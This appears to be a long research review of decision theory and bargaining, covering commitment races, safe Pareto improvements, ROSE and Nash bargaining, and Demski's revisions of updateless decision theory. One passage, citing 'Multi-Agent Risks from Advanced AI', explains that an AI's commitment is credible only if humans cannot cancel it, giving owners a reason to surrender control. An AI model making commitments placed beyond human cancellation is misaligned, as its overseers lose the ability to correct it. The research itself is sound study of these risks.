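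In the most constructive reply, a commenter proposed a two-stage program for Alice. It first tries to settle on a joint policy that both sides regard as best. If that fails because Bob has committed to going straight, it goes straight often enough that he does worse than if he had cooperated. With the payoffs above, the natural joint policy is for both to swerve and get 3. If Alice goes straight 30% of the time against a committed Bob, he gets 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 instead of 3, and she gets 0.7 instead of the 1 she would get by always swerving. The commenter added that when Alice seems to see Bob's commitment, she may be a simulation Bob is running while he decides whether to commit, in which case her readiness to crash could deter him.

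If Bob chooses his program after reading Alice's, this works well, and it risks far less than a policy of never yielding. If he committed without foreseeing hers, the penalty comes too late to influence him, and they crash 30% of the time. If he runs the same kind of program but has a different idea of the best joint policy, each will penalise the other for being unfair. Soto shared the intuition behind the proposal but asked why Bob should adopt Alice's idea of fairness when he could instead punish any idea too far from his own.

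Another reader suggested an agent that is updateless about what it observes but always uses what it calculates. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking, so it would have no reason to race to commit before thinking. It would refuse to pay Omega when the coin is a digit of pi, but the reader could accept that loss because such cases seem rare. Soto answered that the line between observation and calculation is not sharp, and that other agents might not respect it and could gain by committing before they calculate. The reader then asked for a realistic bargaining case in which ignoring one's own calculations is useful, and Soto did not give a detailed one. The proposal therefore seems better than its reception suggests, at least for an AI whose designers would give up some theoretical advantages for predictable behaviour.

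One commenter concluded that decision theory can give people what they want from it only for a single player, and that they should accept that games with several players won't reduce to that case. Soto largely agreed, but thought that practical remedies suited to the actual world might still greatly reduce the problem. He claimed only that he was not more than 80% confident that most superintelligences would easily avoid commitment races from the start.

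### Who has continued the work since mid-2024?

The online copy of Kokotajlo's post lists about a dozen forum posts from between mid-2024 and May 2026 that link to it, including one with "commitment races" in its title. The list is only a rough guide to who still studies the problem, because it omits anyone who does so without linking to the post, as economists might well do.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) argues that agents don't need to hurry. An agent can take as long as it likes to commit, provided it doesn't look at the other side's commitment first. Two agents dividing a pie would each demand about half and add a graded punishment in case the demands added up to more than the whole pie. In the post's example, both demand 51%. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half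 a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each punishment sets off a smaller one, and both end up with 47%.

With this scheme, a small disagreement causes a small loss, but the loss grows quickly. Under the same rule, each extra percentage point that both sides demand lowers each side's share by three points. If both demand 60%, each gets 20% and they destroy more than half the pie. The scheme therefore depends on the two sides guessing each other's idea of a fair share quite closely.

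A commenter gave a different reason to expect fair outcomes: refusing to yield punishes the earlier decision to become immovable and so discourages it. After considering this, the post's author reported a possibly fatal flaw in the original argument. An agent could add an exception to its policy and yield to any agent that became immovable before learning of the exception. This seems to have no downside, since the exception can't encourage agents that don't know about it. But if many agents add it, becoming immovable without knowing about it is a winning strategy, and the race may begin again. The author thought the commenter's explanation might be better, but it works only if a refusal influences even agents too simple to simulate the agent that is refusing.

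Much of the more sustained work comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a small non-profit that tries to prevent conflict between powerful AIs and other outcomes involving vast suffering. It concentrates on safe Pareto improvements, changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off however they would otherwise have bargained. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni, who leads this work at CLR, describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If commitments take time to verify, both AIs may have bound their successors before either learns of the other's commitment. Making the commitment revocable does not clearly help, since an AI known to back down invites high demands.

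A safe Pareto improvement would leave the parties' demands unchanged but make a clash between them less harmful. In Chicken, the drivers might arrange that any collision is a minor one, worth 0.5 to each instead of 0. If they drive exactly as before, neither can end up worse off. But a milder collision makes committing more attractive. In the earlier calculation, Alice committed if she thought Bob was more than 50% likely to wait. With the milder collision, she would commit if she thought the chance was above one third. DiGiovanni therefore treats it as an open question how to ensure that the parties keep bargaining as if conflict were as harmful as before.

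CLR has a partial answer for agents who can read each other's programs. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, explains a 2024 result that such agents plausibly each have a reason to adopt certain strategies. If all of them do, none gets less than it would from the agreement it likes least. This would prevent the worst outcomes without the agents having to agree on what is fair, but the proof needs assumptions about their beliefs that CLR would like to relax.

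The dispute between Soto and his critics has carried over to this work. A reader of the agenda expected smart agents to solve the problem by refusing unfair offers just often enough to make them unprofitable. DiGiovanni replied that this shows only that it is irrational to threaten someone known to have such a policy. The threatener may have committed while expecting a different policy. This seems to be the strongest point on Soto's side, and neither discussion contains a good answer to it. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni describes a general model of agents who can make commitments and notes that it does not imply they will reach a Nash equilibrium.

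CLR's agenda counts commitment races among the dangers that are hard to reduce reliably, and mostly aims to limit the damage if a race happens. CLR also plans to test whether current AI models endorse commitments that would later rule out safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) explains how such tests might work.

The effort is small. When the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) announced a course on safe Pareto improvements, it estimated the work on them at about 2.5 full-time equivalents. CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) reports that its executive director left that post in January and that a new research director left in August. CLR's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that very limited capacity was slowing the agenda. Only one of CLR's eight summer fellows was working on safe Pareto improvements, while six were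 studying the personalities AI models take on.

Some academic researchers study commitment between AI systems without using the language of logical time. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study safe Pareto improvements based on promises that others can verify afterwards, which is less demanding than reading a program's code in advance. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) studies agents that learn to make commitments before they play. It notes that no one-sided, unconditional commitment produces mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Conditional commitments can, but they may require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which is often impractical.

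*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites Kokotajlo and adds a practical concern. An AI's commitment is credible only to the extent that humans cannot cancel it. People who want their AI to bargain well therefore have a reason to give up control over it, and they may have to do so before they know what other people's AIs have committed to.

Some early work also examines how current models behave. In *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings*, Chan (2025) studied prediction in situations where agents with partly conflicting aims influence each other without communicating. One reader thought the results showed a tendency to cooperate with similar reasoners, but that different models would also need further, possibly quite advanced, abilities to cooperate successfully.

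The usual advice for avoiding a commitment race is to wait and learn more before committing. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that waiting can rule out some deals, because they benefit both sides only while neither knows how things will turn out. The counterfactual mugging has this structure. A rule against all early commitments would prevent these deals along with the dangerous commitments.

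## What did the work on fair bargaining produce, and who took it up?

Most proposed ways out of a commitment race assume that each side already has some idea of a fair split. Researchers at MIRI and people close to them asked what makes a split fair, and what an agent should do when the other side disagrees. Yudkowsky gave a usable answer to the second question in 2013. Work on the first question produced a bargaining rule that rewards threats less than the standard rules do, and a theory that treats one agent's conflicting wishes as parties to a bargain. Few people have built on the rule or the theory.

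### The Nash bargaining solution

Bargaining theory starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. The mathematician John Nash proposed that the parties should choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over that point:

(*u*ₐ − *d*ₐ) × (*u*ᵦ − *d*ᵦ)

Here *u*ₐ is Alice's utility from the agreement and *d*ₐ is her utility without one, and the other two terms are the same for Bob. Suppose they can share $10 if they agree on how to divide it, and otherwise get nothing. If each dollar is worth the same to them as the last, the product is largest when each gets $5. If Alice would have $4 even without a deal, the product is (*x* − 4) × (10 − *x*), where *x* is her share, and it is largest when she gets $7 and Bob gets $3.

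The solution does not require comparing Alice's utility with Bob's. Doubling all of her utilities doubles every product, so the same outcome still has the largest product.

One rival to Nash's rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each party the same fraction of the most it could hope for. Both rules split the $10 evenly when neither party has anything to fall back on. But suppose someone forbids any split that gives Alice more than $5. Under Nash's rule she still gets $5, because the split with the highest product is still allowed. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution she gets $3.33 and Bob gets $6.67. Appel found it baffling that Nash's rule ignores the lost options, since Alice could have used them as bargaining chips. A reader defended this feature, arguing that it makes the result depend less on how people happen to define the game.

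### Meeting an unfair offer

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), Yudkowsky assumed some definition of fairness and asked how an agent should use it. The idea came from a MIRI workshop. In his example, two programs that can read each other's code play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both get 3 if they both cooperate and 2 if they both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The totals are (12, 12) if both always cooperate and (8, 8) if both always defect.

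Suppose the second program will cooperate in only three rounds, and only if the first cooperates in all four. That would give them (9, 14), better for both than (8, 8). Yudkowsky thought the first program should refuse, because if it accepted such offers, anyone who could read its code would offer it nothing better.

But the second program may sincerely believe that (11, 13) is fair. Yudkowsky suggested that the first could then accept something like (10, 11). The first would get less than the 12 it considers fair, but the second would also get less than the 12 it would have had by agreeing to (12, 12), so it would gain nothing from a standard of fairness that favors itself. Each program prepares a series of outcomes that get steadily worse for both sides, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98), and they settle where the two series meet.

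Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, proposed in the comments that each side should get what the other side considers its fair share. In the example, that gives (11, 12), which is better for both than (10, 11). But an agent's payoff then doesn't depend on its own idea of fairness, so it loses nothing by taking a harsh view of what the other deserves, whether as a threat or out of spite. Yudkowsky's extra penalty gives the other side a reason not to provoke it. Another commenter worked out that if both agents choose their penalties as well as they can, the penalties shrink towards zero and the outcome approaches Armstrong's. The penalty is therefore best seen as a loss that agents accept because they don't trust each other.

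*Cooperative Oracles*, a June 2017 post, extended the idea to any number of players by giving each a "fair set" of outcomes that it does not consider exploitative.

Yudkowsky later gave a simpler form of the rule, in a work of fiction, for cases where the only outcomes are a deal or no deal. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who thinks $5 is fair always accepts $5 or more. If the proposer wants to keep more than $5, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5 ÷ *k*, where *k* is the number of dollars the proposer would keep. Any demand above $5 therefore earns the proposer slightly less than $5 on average.

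| Proposer keeps | Chance of acceptance (just under) | Responder's average | Average sum lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $7 | 71% | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| $8 | 63% | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| $9 | 56% | $0.56 | $4.44 |

A responder who refused every unfair offer would get nothing in any of these cases, while one who accepted them all would attract demands for $9 or more. The rule avoids both problems, but as the last column shows, the players can lose money even when neither is trying to exploit the other. If the proposer honestly believes that $6 is its fair share, the two lose the whole $10 in about one game out of six. The children in Yudkowsky's story reduce the loss by playing repeatedly until their ideas of fairness converge. That may not work between strangers with very different minds, because an agent that readily adopts others' ideas of fairness gives them a reason to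 distort those ideas.

Since 2024 the rule's supporters have applied it to threats as well as offers. Suppose that in Chicken each driver loses 100 in a crash, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 5, and the one who swerves loses 1. If they toss a coin to decide who swerves, each averages 2, which seems fair. An agent following the rule swerves 97% of the time against a driver who has committed to going straight. The committed driver then averages 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, less than the 2 from accepting the coin toss. The agent averages about −4, compared with −1 if it always swerved and −100 if it never did.

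Supporters conclude that intelligent agents will rarely threaten anyone who follows the rule and have no need to race to commit. But as DiGiovanni said in reply to a similar argument, such a policy deters only those who expected it when they made their commitments. The rule also requires a reasonably accurate estimate of what the other side stands to gain. Its supporters advise an agent that knows nothing about the other's payoffs never to give in, which in this game guarantees a crash.

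Random refusal has become a familiar idea on LessWrong. A commenter on *a case for fairness enforcing irrational behavior* called it the "typical algorithm" for enforcing fairness. The reply was that it can't help when Alice decides everything and Bob has no way to refuse or punish her, so only her own concern for fairness can protect him.

### How threats distort a bargain

This leaves open what a fair split is, and the usual answers are seriously flawed because they reward threats. If Alice finds a way to make Bob lose $6 at no cost to herself, she can threaten to use it if they don't agree on how to split the $10. Bob's disagreement point then falls to −$6, and Nash's rule gives Alice $8 and Bob $2 instead of $5 each. She gains 50 cents for every dollar of harm she threatens.

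Appel found the same defect in the CoCo ("cooperation/competition") value, which Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai devised for people who can pay each other. In their example, Alice and Bob sell hot dogs. The beach has twice as many customers as the airport, Alice sells twice as efficiently as Bob, and each earns half as much if they choose the same place. Each cell lists Alice's profit first.

| | Bob at the beach | Bob at the airport |
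|---|---|---|
| **Alice at the beach** | $100, $50 | $200, $50 |
| **Alice at the airport** | $100, $100 | $50, $25 |

Alice and Bob earn the most in total, $250, when Alice goes to the beach and Bob goes to the airport. The CoCo method first credits each with half, $125. It then adjusts the shares based on a hypothetical contest in which each tries to out-earn the other by as much as possible. Both would go to the beach, where Alice would earn $50 more than Bob, so half of that difference, $25, moves from Bob to her. Alice ends up with $150 and Bob with $100, which means she pays him $50 to go to the airport.

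Appel also worked out how to apply the method when people can't pay each other. At any efficient outcome, a small change that helps Alice hurts Bob, and the ratio of her gain to his loss can serve as the price in an imaginary currency. The solution is an outcome at which neither would owe the other any of this currency. In a simple bargaining problem, this is the Nash solution. Appel then learned that the economist John Harsanyi had reached the same general theory in 1963.

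The defect comes from the imaginary contest. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* (2022), Appel points out that a player who acquires a weapon the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid can demand $500 without using it. If Bob gains the power to ruin $100 of Alice's takings wherever she sets up her stall, she comes out $50 behind in the contest instead of $50 ahead, and the CoCo shares become $100 for her and $150 for him.

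Appel traced this to the assumption that extra options never hurt the person who has them. In the game of Chicken, a driver whose car came without a steering wheel can count on others to swerve. If the car is then fitted with a wheel, the others will demand that this driver sometimes swerve too. A rule that resists threats must therefore allow some extra options to leave the person who has them worse off.

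Appel's first fix was to allow only fallback plans that each side would want to carry out, given the other's plan. That rules out harm for its own sake, but it usually leaves many possible fallbacks and no principled way to choose between them. A commenter objected that an updateless agent may really want a policy of always going straight in Chicken, so one can't dismiss it as an empty threat.

### The ROSE value

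In September 2022 Appel proposed a different rule, the ROSE value, which stands for "random-order surplus extraction". It imagines a coin toss for who moves first, works out what each side would get in either case, and takes the average. With the hot-dog sellers it works like this:

1. If Alice goes first, she takes the beach. Bob would now earn $50 in either place, so a payment of one cent is enough to send him to the airport. She keeps about $200 and he gets about $50.
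2. If Bob goes first, he takes the beach. Alice would now earn $100 in either place, so for one cent she goes to the airport, and he keeps about $100. But together they are now making only $200. Alice therefore offers to guarantee him his $100 if he goes to the airport instead. The total rises to $250, and she keeps $150.
3. The averages are $175 for Alice and $75 for Bob, so she really goes to the beach and pays him $25 to go to the airport.

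Alice's ROSE value is *M* ÷ 2 + (*S*ₐ − *S*ᵦ) ÷ 2, where *M* is the largest total they can reach ($250), and *S*ₐ and *S*ᵦ are the most each can extract by going first ($200 and $100).

Bob's new weapon doesn't change these figures. If he goes first and uses it, Alice can earn nothing in either place, so he no longer has to leave her $100. But the total has also fallen by $100, so he still gets only $100.

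The result is connected to Armstrong's version of Yudkowsky's rule. Suppose each seller thinks it would be fair for them to have gone first. Alice then thinks Bob deserves $50, and Bob thinks Alice deserves $150. If each gets only what the other considers fair, they receive $200 in total out of a possible $250. Splitting the remaining $50 equally gives Alice $175 and Bob $75.

Appel proved that ROSE is the only rule that meets five conditions when one party can act and the other can only pay. Neither party may get less than it could secure alone, the parties may not waste anything, and adding a duplicate option must not change the result. The party who acts must never lose by gaining an option, and being able to destroy the other's utility at no loss to itself must not change the result. Appel had no equally convincing proof for the case where both parties can act.

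The price the rule sets depends heavily on which actions the model includes and which moment it starts from. A reader asked how a baker could make a living under the rule in the simple case. Once Bob has baked a loaf, he can only give it to Alice or throw it away, so she owes him one cent. The same reader suggested that Bob call Alice before baking. If the ingredients cost $1, she would then have to promise him $1.01. In Appel's example, where both sides can name a price and walk away, an item worth $5 to the seller and $13 to the buyer sells for $9.

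The two-party rule needed a further change to work for larger groups. Economists often divide gains by the Shapley value, which gives each person the average amount they add when people join the group in random order. Appel imagined a house with a bomb that will go off unless someone gives it a dollar, and treated the bomb as a player that gets 0 by exploding and loses 1 by not exploding. Combining Shapley's method with the two-party rule gave the bomb slightly more than −1, which is still worse than the 0 it would get by exploding. Appel instead put all the players in a random order and let each extract what it could from those after it. This way, nobody gets less than they could guarantee for themselves.

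When the parties can't pay each other, a ROSE agreement depends much less on the disagreement point than a Nash agreement does. Suppose two people have settled on a plan and then learn that they would be eaten by sharks if they failed to agree. Under ROSE, they don't need to change the plan unless one of them had been using the old disagreement point to limit what the other could ask for. A ROSE agreement is also always at least as good for both people as tossing a coin to decide who gets their way, which Nash's rule does not guarantee.

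ROSE has gaps too. A single problem can have several ROSE points, so the parties must still bargain over which to choose, and Appel could not prove that one always exists when people can't pay each other. Conditional threats, which hurt Bob only if he resists, still work. What Alice gets from such a threat depends on what she gains when Bob gives in, not on how badly she could hurt him, so a worse weapon isn't worth more if a milder one would already make him yield. This improves on the CoCo value but solves only part of the problem, since most threats people worry about are conditional. Appel later reported finding a rule that provably avoided this weakness, though it still needed much work.

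### Geometric rationality

Garrabrant found new uses for Nash's rule while Appel was looking for a replacement. *Geometric Rationality* (Garrabrant, 2022) gathers several techniques that tend to maximise a geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. Nash's rule maximises the product of Alice's and Bob's gains, so it also maximises the geometric mean of those gains. Someone with an equal chance of being Alice or Bob would therefore choose Nash's rule if they averaged the two gains geometrically.

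This kind of average can favour a compromise that an ordinary average would not. Suppose one option gives Alice 1 and Bob 0, and another gives Alice 0 and Bob 1. The product of their payoffs is 0 under either option, but choosing by coin toss gives each person an expected payoff of ½, and the product is then ¼. *unpacking geometric rationality*, an exposition from December 2025, explains that the parties may prefer a mixed strategy for this reason. Its author was puzzled by Garrabrant's claim that Nash bargaining lets agents agree on a "policy" instead of an act, before realising that a policy here means a set of probabilities for the available acts.

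Kelly betting, a rule for how much to stake, applies the same average, the geometric mean, to one person's money. Suppose a bettor has a 60% chance of doubling any stake and otherwise loses it. Staking everything every time maximises the arithmetic mean of wealth, but leaves the bettor with nothing after ten bets in more than 99% of cases. Maximising the geometric mean means staking 20% of current wealth each time.

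In *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority*, Garrabrant defends the Kelly rule by treating a bettor's possible future selves as stakeholders in the decision. If the self who will see a win controls 60% of the money and bets it on winning, and the self who will see a loss controls 40% and bets it on losing, the two bets combine into a net stake of 20%, the amount the Kelly rule recommends.

Garrabrant treated conflicting wishes within one person in the same way. If two thirds of someone wants to save the world and one third wants to play video games, a majority vote would leave no time for games, while Nash bargaining would give games a third of the time. In a more elaborate version, the person could be in any of five situations, where effort does one, two, three, four or five times as much good. The altruistic part values good equally in every situation, so it gives up time where effort achieves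 little. The part that wants to play cares only about the situation it is in. The best bargain spends none of the time on saving the world in the first situation, half in the second, and two thirds, three quarters and four fifths in the other three.

### Does this require giving up a standard axiom?

A preference for coin tosses conflicts with the usual theory of rational choice, in which an agent never ranks a gamble above every one of its possible outcomes. Garrabrant rejected the theory's independence axiom. Under this axiom, someone who prefers Boston to Atlanta should also prefer Boston to Atlanta as the fallback for an 80% chance of California.

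His example is a married couple choosing where to live for the rest of their lives. The following figures illustrate it, with failure to agree worth 0 to each spouse.

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| **Bob** | 1 | 4 | 10 |

If California isn't possible, they choose Boston, because its product is 8 and Atlanta's is 3. But if Bob has an 80% chance of a job in California, the couple prefer Atlanta as the fallback. With Boston as the fallback, Alice expects 2 and Bob expects 8.8, for a product of 17.6. With Atlanta, she expects 2.2 and he expects 8.2, for a product of 18.04. Bob already expects to do so well that it seems fair to let Alice have the fallback she prefers.

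Normally such an agent could be exploited. If the job falls through, someone could offer to let the couple move to Boston after all for a penny. Garrabrant answers that they would decline because they are updateless, meaning they stick to the plan that was fair before they knew the result, as an agent that pays Omega does. Demski has since built a version of updateless decision theory on the same kind of average.

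Years earlier, Dai had described a related case in which one AI wants at least 60% of the universe turned into paperclips and another wants 60% turned into staples. They consider merging into an AI that maximises the sum of their utilities. The merged AI would devote itself entirely to whichever goal was slightly more likely to succeed, so the AI with the other goal would refuse to merge. Both might accept a coin toss to choose the goal. A reader replied that they could toss the coin first and then build an ordinary AI to pursue the winner's goal, which would not require the new AI to violate the axiom.

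Another reader argued that the couple don't need to violate the axiom either, because their combined utility function can treat "Atlanta after Bob gets the offer" and "Atlanta after he doesn't" as different outcomes. But the function still has to depend on how likely the offer was. If the chance had been 20% instead of 80%, the couple would have chosen a different fallback, Boston, for the case where Bob gets no offer.

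A better way to save the independence axiom is for the couple to bargain once, at the start, over how much each person's utility should count, and to maximise the weighted sum from then on. With weights in proportion to 1 ÷ 2.2 for Alice and 1 ÷ 8.2 for Bob, they prefer Atlanta to Boston and California to both. Garrabrant's theory then describes how to set the weights, and the agent that uses them is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. This seems right for an agent that can foresee its options. Garrabrant's approach still offers something new for an agent that keeps meeting possibilities it had not considered, because that agent would have to keep working out what weights it would have agreed to.

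A more practical objection was that Bob could pay Alice to move to Boston, which might suit both better than the fallback to Atlanta. Garrabrant replied that he had chosen a large decision so that fair compensation would not obviously be possible. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* warns more generally that the Nash solution can mislead when the model leaves out such payments. Suppose ten tokens are worth $1 each to Alice and $10 each to Bob. Nash's rule, applied to the tokens alone, gives them five each, worth $5 to her and $50 to him. If Bob instead takes all ten and pays her $30, she ends up with $30 and he ends up with $70.

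### Later work

Yudkowsky's rule has spread furthest. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2024 result on safe Pareto improvements and its 2026 agenda both link to the 2013 post.

ROSE has attracted much less work. *Looking for intuitions to extend bargaining notions* (ProgramCrafter, 2024) suggested two variants. One would average over sequences in which the same agent can act more than once, with weights still to be chosen. The other would allow for value lost when one party pays another. The post seems to have received no answers. Geometric rationality drew more readers, and some named it among the best work of its year, but one admirer was sad not to have seen more built on it.

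The economists Ray and Vohra (2024) study bargains in which some members of a group can threaten to leave and make their own deal. Their solution maximises a product of gains, as Nash's does, but treats these threats as limits on the outcome and does not subtract them from anyone's payoff. Suppose three people share $12 equally, and two of them could make $6 without the third. The two already get $8 between them, so their threat changes nothing. ROSE similarly uses the disagreement point to limit what people can demand, not as a base for measuring their gains.

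## How has Abram Demski revised updateless decision theory since leaving MIRI?

Since mid-2024 Demski has mainly been trying to make updateless decision theory (UDT) compatible with learning, so that an agent can recover from a bad prior. He extended an existing proposal for letting an agent correct its prior, and in November 2025 turned it into a formula based on Nash bargaining. The formula lets an AI learn what people value in a case where ordinary UDT fails, but it can give the same answers as an agent that simply updates in some of the puzzles that made UDT attractive.

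### A possibility the agent had not considered

Macé, Clifton and Kollin proposed open-minded updatelessness in July 2023, in a post for the Center on Long-Term Risk. They asked what an agent should do if it commits to a policy and then thinks of a possibility that would have made it choose a different one. They worried that commitment races could push AIs to become updateless before the AIs had thought of much that matters.

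Their example is a game of Chicken between Alice and a driver who predicts her policy perfectly and chooses his best response. Alice gets 0 if only he swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash. As in Soto's version, her best policy depends on the probability *p* of meeting a "crazy" driver, who goes straight whatever her policy is. Never swerving gets her −10*p* on average, and always swerving gets her −1, so she should swerve if *p* is above 0.1.

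Now suppose Alice has never considered the crazy driver. She has committed to going straight and sees a car coming straight at her, which she had thought impossible. A closed-minded agent keeps to its plan and crashes, whereas an open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had at the start, given everything it can now conceive of, and follows the best policy under that prior. If Alice decides she should have given the crazy driver a probability of one half, never giving way is worth −5 under that prior, so she swerves.

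Deciding what the right prior was is different from updating on what Alice sees. If she decides that the right prior for the crazy driver was 5%, then never giving way was the better policy, worth −0.5, so she keeps going even though only a crazy driver would be coming at her.

Open-mindedness also makes an agent exploitable. An ordinary driver may foresee that going straight will make Alice think of crazy drivers and give way. He then goes straight, and she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues showed that an agent can't always both avoid such exploitation and follow the policy that is best by its revised prior. They described a second version that doesn't revise its policy when doing so would invite exploitation. They preferred the first version because under the second, Alice never gives way in this game, even to a driver who really is crazy.

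They did not say how to choose the revised prior. A rule popular among philosophers keeps the ratios between the old probabilities unchanged, but it doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get. Critics also point out that discovering a possibility can be evidence about the old ones. A commenter on LessWrong suggested that Alice could set aside some probability from the start for things she hadn't thought of. The reply was that this might prevent some bad commitments, but that once Alice thought of the crazy driver, she would still have to decide whether to judge her policy by the old prior or a revised one.

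### The same coin every week

Demski published *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* in August 2024, six weeks after the team left MIRI. Macé, Clifton and Kollin had focused on possibilities an agent had missed, and Demski argued that an agent may also need to stop acting on possibilities it has always known about.

In his main example, Omega runs the counterfactual mugging again and again on a single coin flip. The coin landed tails, and Omega comes every week to ask for $100. Had it landed heads, Omega would have come every week with $10,000, as long as the agent would have paid that week on tails. The totals for an agent that always pays are:

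| Weeks | Paid on tails | Received on heads | Average by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| 10 | $1,000 | $100,000 | $49,500 |
| 100 | $10,000 | $1,000,000 | $495,000 |
| 2,600 (50 years) | $260,000 | $26,000,000 | $12,870,000 |

A strict UDT agent keeps assigning heads a probability of one half, so each payment raises its expected winnings by $4,950 and it pays forever. Demski assumed that the agent can afford this and values every dollar equally. He expected many readers to feel foolish by the hundredth week for spending money on a world that never existed, and even more foolish if Omega used a digit of pi instead of a coin.

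He considered two ways an agent might stop paying. One is a principle he called Eventual Learning, under which the agent acts on out-of-date beliefs that gradually catch up, so every observation eventually counts. If its beliefs lag a year behind, it pays for 52 weeks, $5,200 in all, and stops in week 53, when the result of the toss counts. If Omega tossed a new coin every week, the agent would keep paying, because each result would be too recent to count. Demski wanted agents to pay in that case. He did not endorse Eventual Learning as a rule of rationality, and used it mainly to show how badly UDT can fail to learn.

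The other way, which Garrabrant and Appel had both suggested, is to treat the possible worlds as parties to a bargain. Suppose that the agent has $500 and Omega will come five times. Demski multiplied what the agent would end up with on heads by what it would end up with on tails:

| Payments | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
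| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | $5,450 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | $10,400 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | $15,350 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | $20,300 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | $25,250 | 0 |

A strict UDT agent pays all five times and loses everything on tails. An agent that maximises the product pays twice, and it would still pay only twice if Omega came a hundred times.

The calculation assumes that both branches would get nothing if they failed to agree. If the agent would instead keep its $500, paying can only make it worse off on tails, so there is no basis for a bargain. Demski recognised that the heads branch has nothing to offer in return. He imagined the payments as part of a larger deal between many possibilities, but he had not worked out that deal.

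Several readers of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* were happy to keep paying. One thought a lifetime of payments was still a very good bet, and another saw no difference between weekly visits from Omega and a single visit in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. Demski admitted that the example convinced only people who already shared his intuition. The readers seem to be right about this case, because if paying once is wise and a dollar never becomes more valuable, repetition alone is no reason to stop.

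### Lizard World

Demski came to think that another example in the essay, a new version of the predictor who rewards one way of behaving, made a better case. Suppose an agent initially gives a 50% probability to Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. The agent in fact lives on Earth, where Omega asks it for $100. Paying has an expected value of $4,950 if the agent is on Earth, or $2,475 when weighted by the 50% prior. Refusing earns the lizards' reward if the agent is in Lizard World. If that reward is above $4,950, a UDT agent refuses to pay Omega, no matter how long it has lived on Earth. If Lizard World has a probability of only 1%, the reward must exceed $490,050.

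The usual claim that UDT pays in the counterfactual mugging therefore assumes that nothing else in the prior affects the choice. This is easy to stipulate in a puzzle, but an agent needs a broad prior to learn what sort of world it is in, and such a prior will include many strange worlds.

One reader objected that worlds punishing a policy might cancel out worlds rewarding it. Demski agreed that he had overstated the problem, but he still expected that in many situations, worlds a UDT agent isn't in would influence it more than what it knows about its own world, if its prior is broad. Another reader pointed out that false beliefs can mislead ordinary agents too, such as someone who never eats an apple because they think a god will reward them after death for abstaining. Demski thought UDT was worse off, and he seems to be right, because a UDT agent keeps acting on its prior even after seeing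 conclusive evidence.

Demski argues for revising the prior by imagining an AI that uses UDT, whose designers know exactly what humans want but still have to give it a prior. They would like to use the human prior, which nobody can write down, but they have narrowed it to two candidates. An even mixture of the two would be catastrophic by the standards of the correct one. The designers would want the AI to find out which candidate is correct and drop the other, which a strict UDT agent would not do. Demski thinks humans are in a similar position, because they are still working out which prior they endorse, so they should not be strictly updateless either.

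A critic replied that nobody can tell in advance which updates are safe. Some other agent could punish the AI for learning which prior it endorses, just as for learning anything else. Demski was willing to assume this wouldn't happen in theoretical results, provided the theory still behaved fairly sensibly when the assumption failed. He added that in a repeated problem, an agent could accept some offers and refuse the rest, and so get part of the benefit of being updateless without losing too much in any one branch. The critic answered that the agent would still have to choose between learning and commitment each time. These positions are compatible, because spreading the choices out limits how much the agent can lose in one branch but doesn't remove the trade-off.

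### Geometric UDT

The LessWrong user cousin_it did not see why the AI in Demski's argument had to update at all. Suppose one envelope contains $100, another leads to a $10,000 loss, and a long calculation reveals which is which. A UDT agent can adopt the policy of doing the calculation and opening whichever envelope turns out to contain the $100. Demski's answer grew into *Geometric UDT* (2025), which he presented as the concrete proposal his earlier essay had lacked.

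Demski begins with a case where UDT works. An AI's designers know that humans value either puppies or rainbows and give each a probability of one half. The AI can find out which within seconds. Filling the universe with what humans value is worth 100 if that is rainbows but 90 if it is puppies, which are harder to make. Filling it with the other is worth nothing. Always making rainbows averages 50, always making puppies averages 45, and finding out first averages 95. An AI using UDT therefore finds out first, so it behaves as if it were learning.

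UDT stops behaving this way if humans also care about what the AI would have made had they valued the other thing. Demski calls such values "nosy neighbours", a name he credits to Appel. Someone who cares about what happens inside abstract mathematical worlds, for example, has such values. A detailed simulation of another world can also give people facts about that world to care about. One commenter noted that people without nosy values wouldn't mind if everyone around them were being tortured.

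If humans care equally about both worlds, the values are:

| Policy | If humans value puppies | If humans value rainbows | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 180 | 0 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 200 | 100 |
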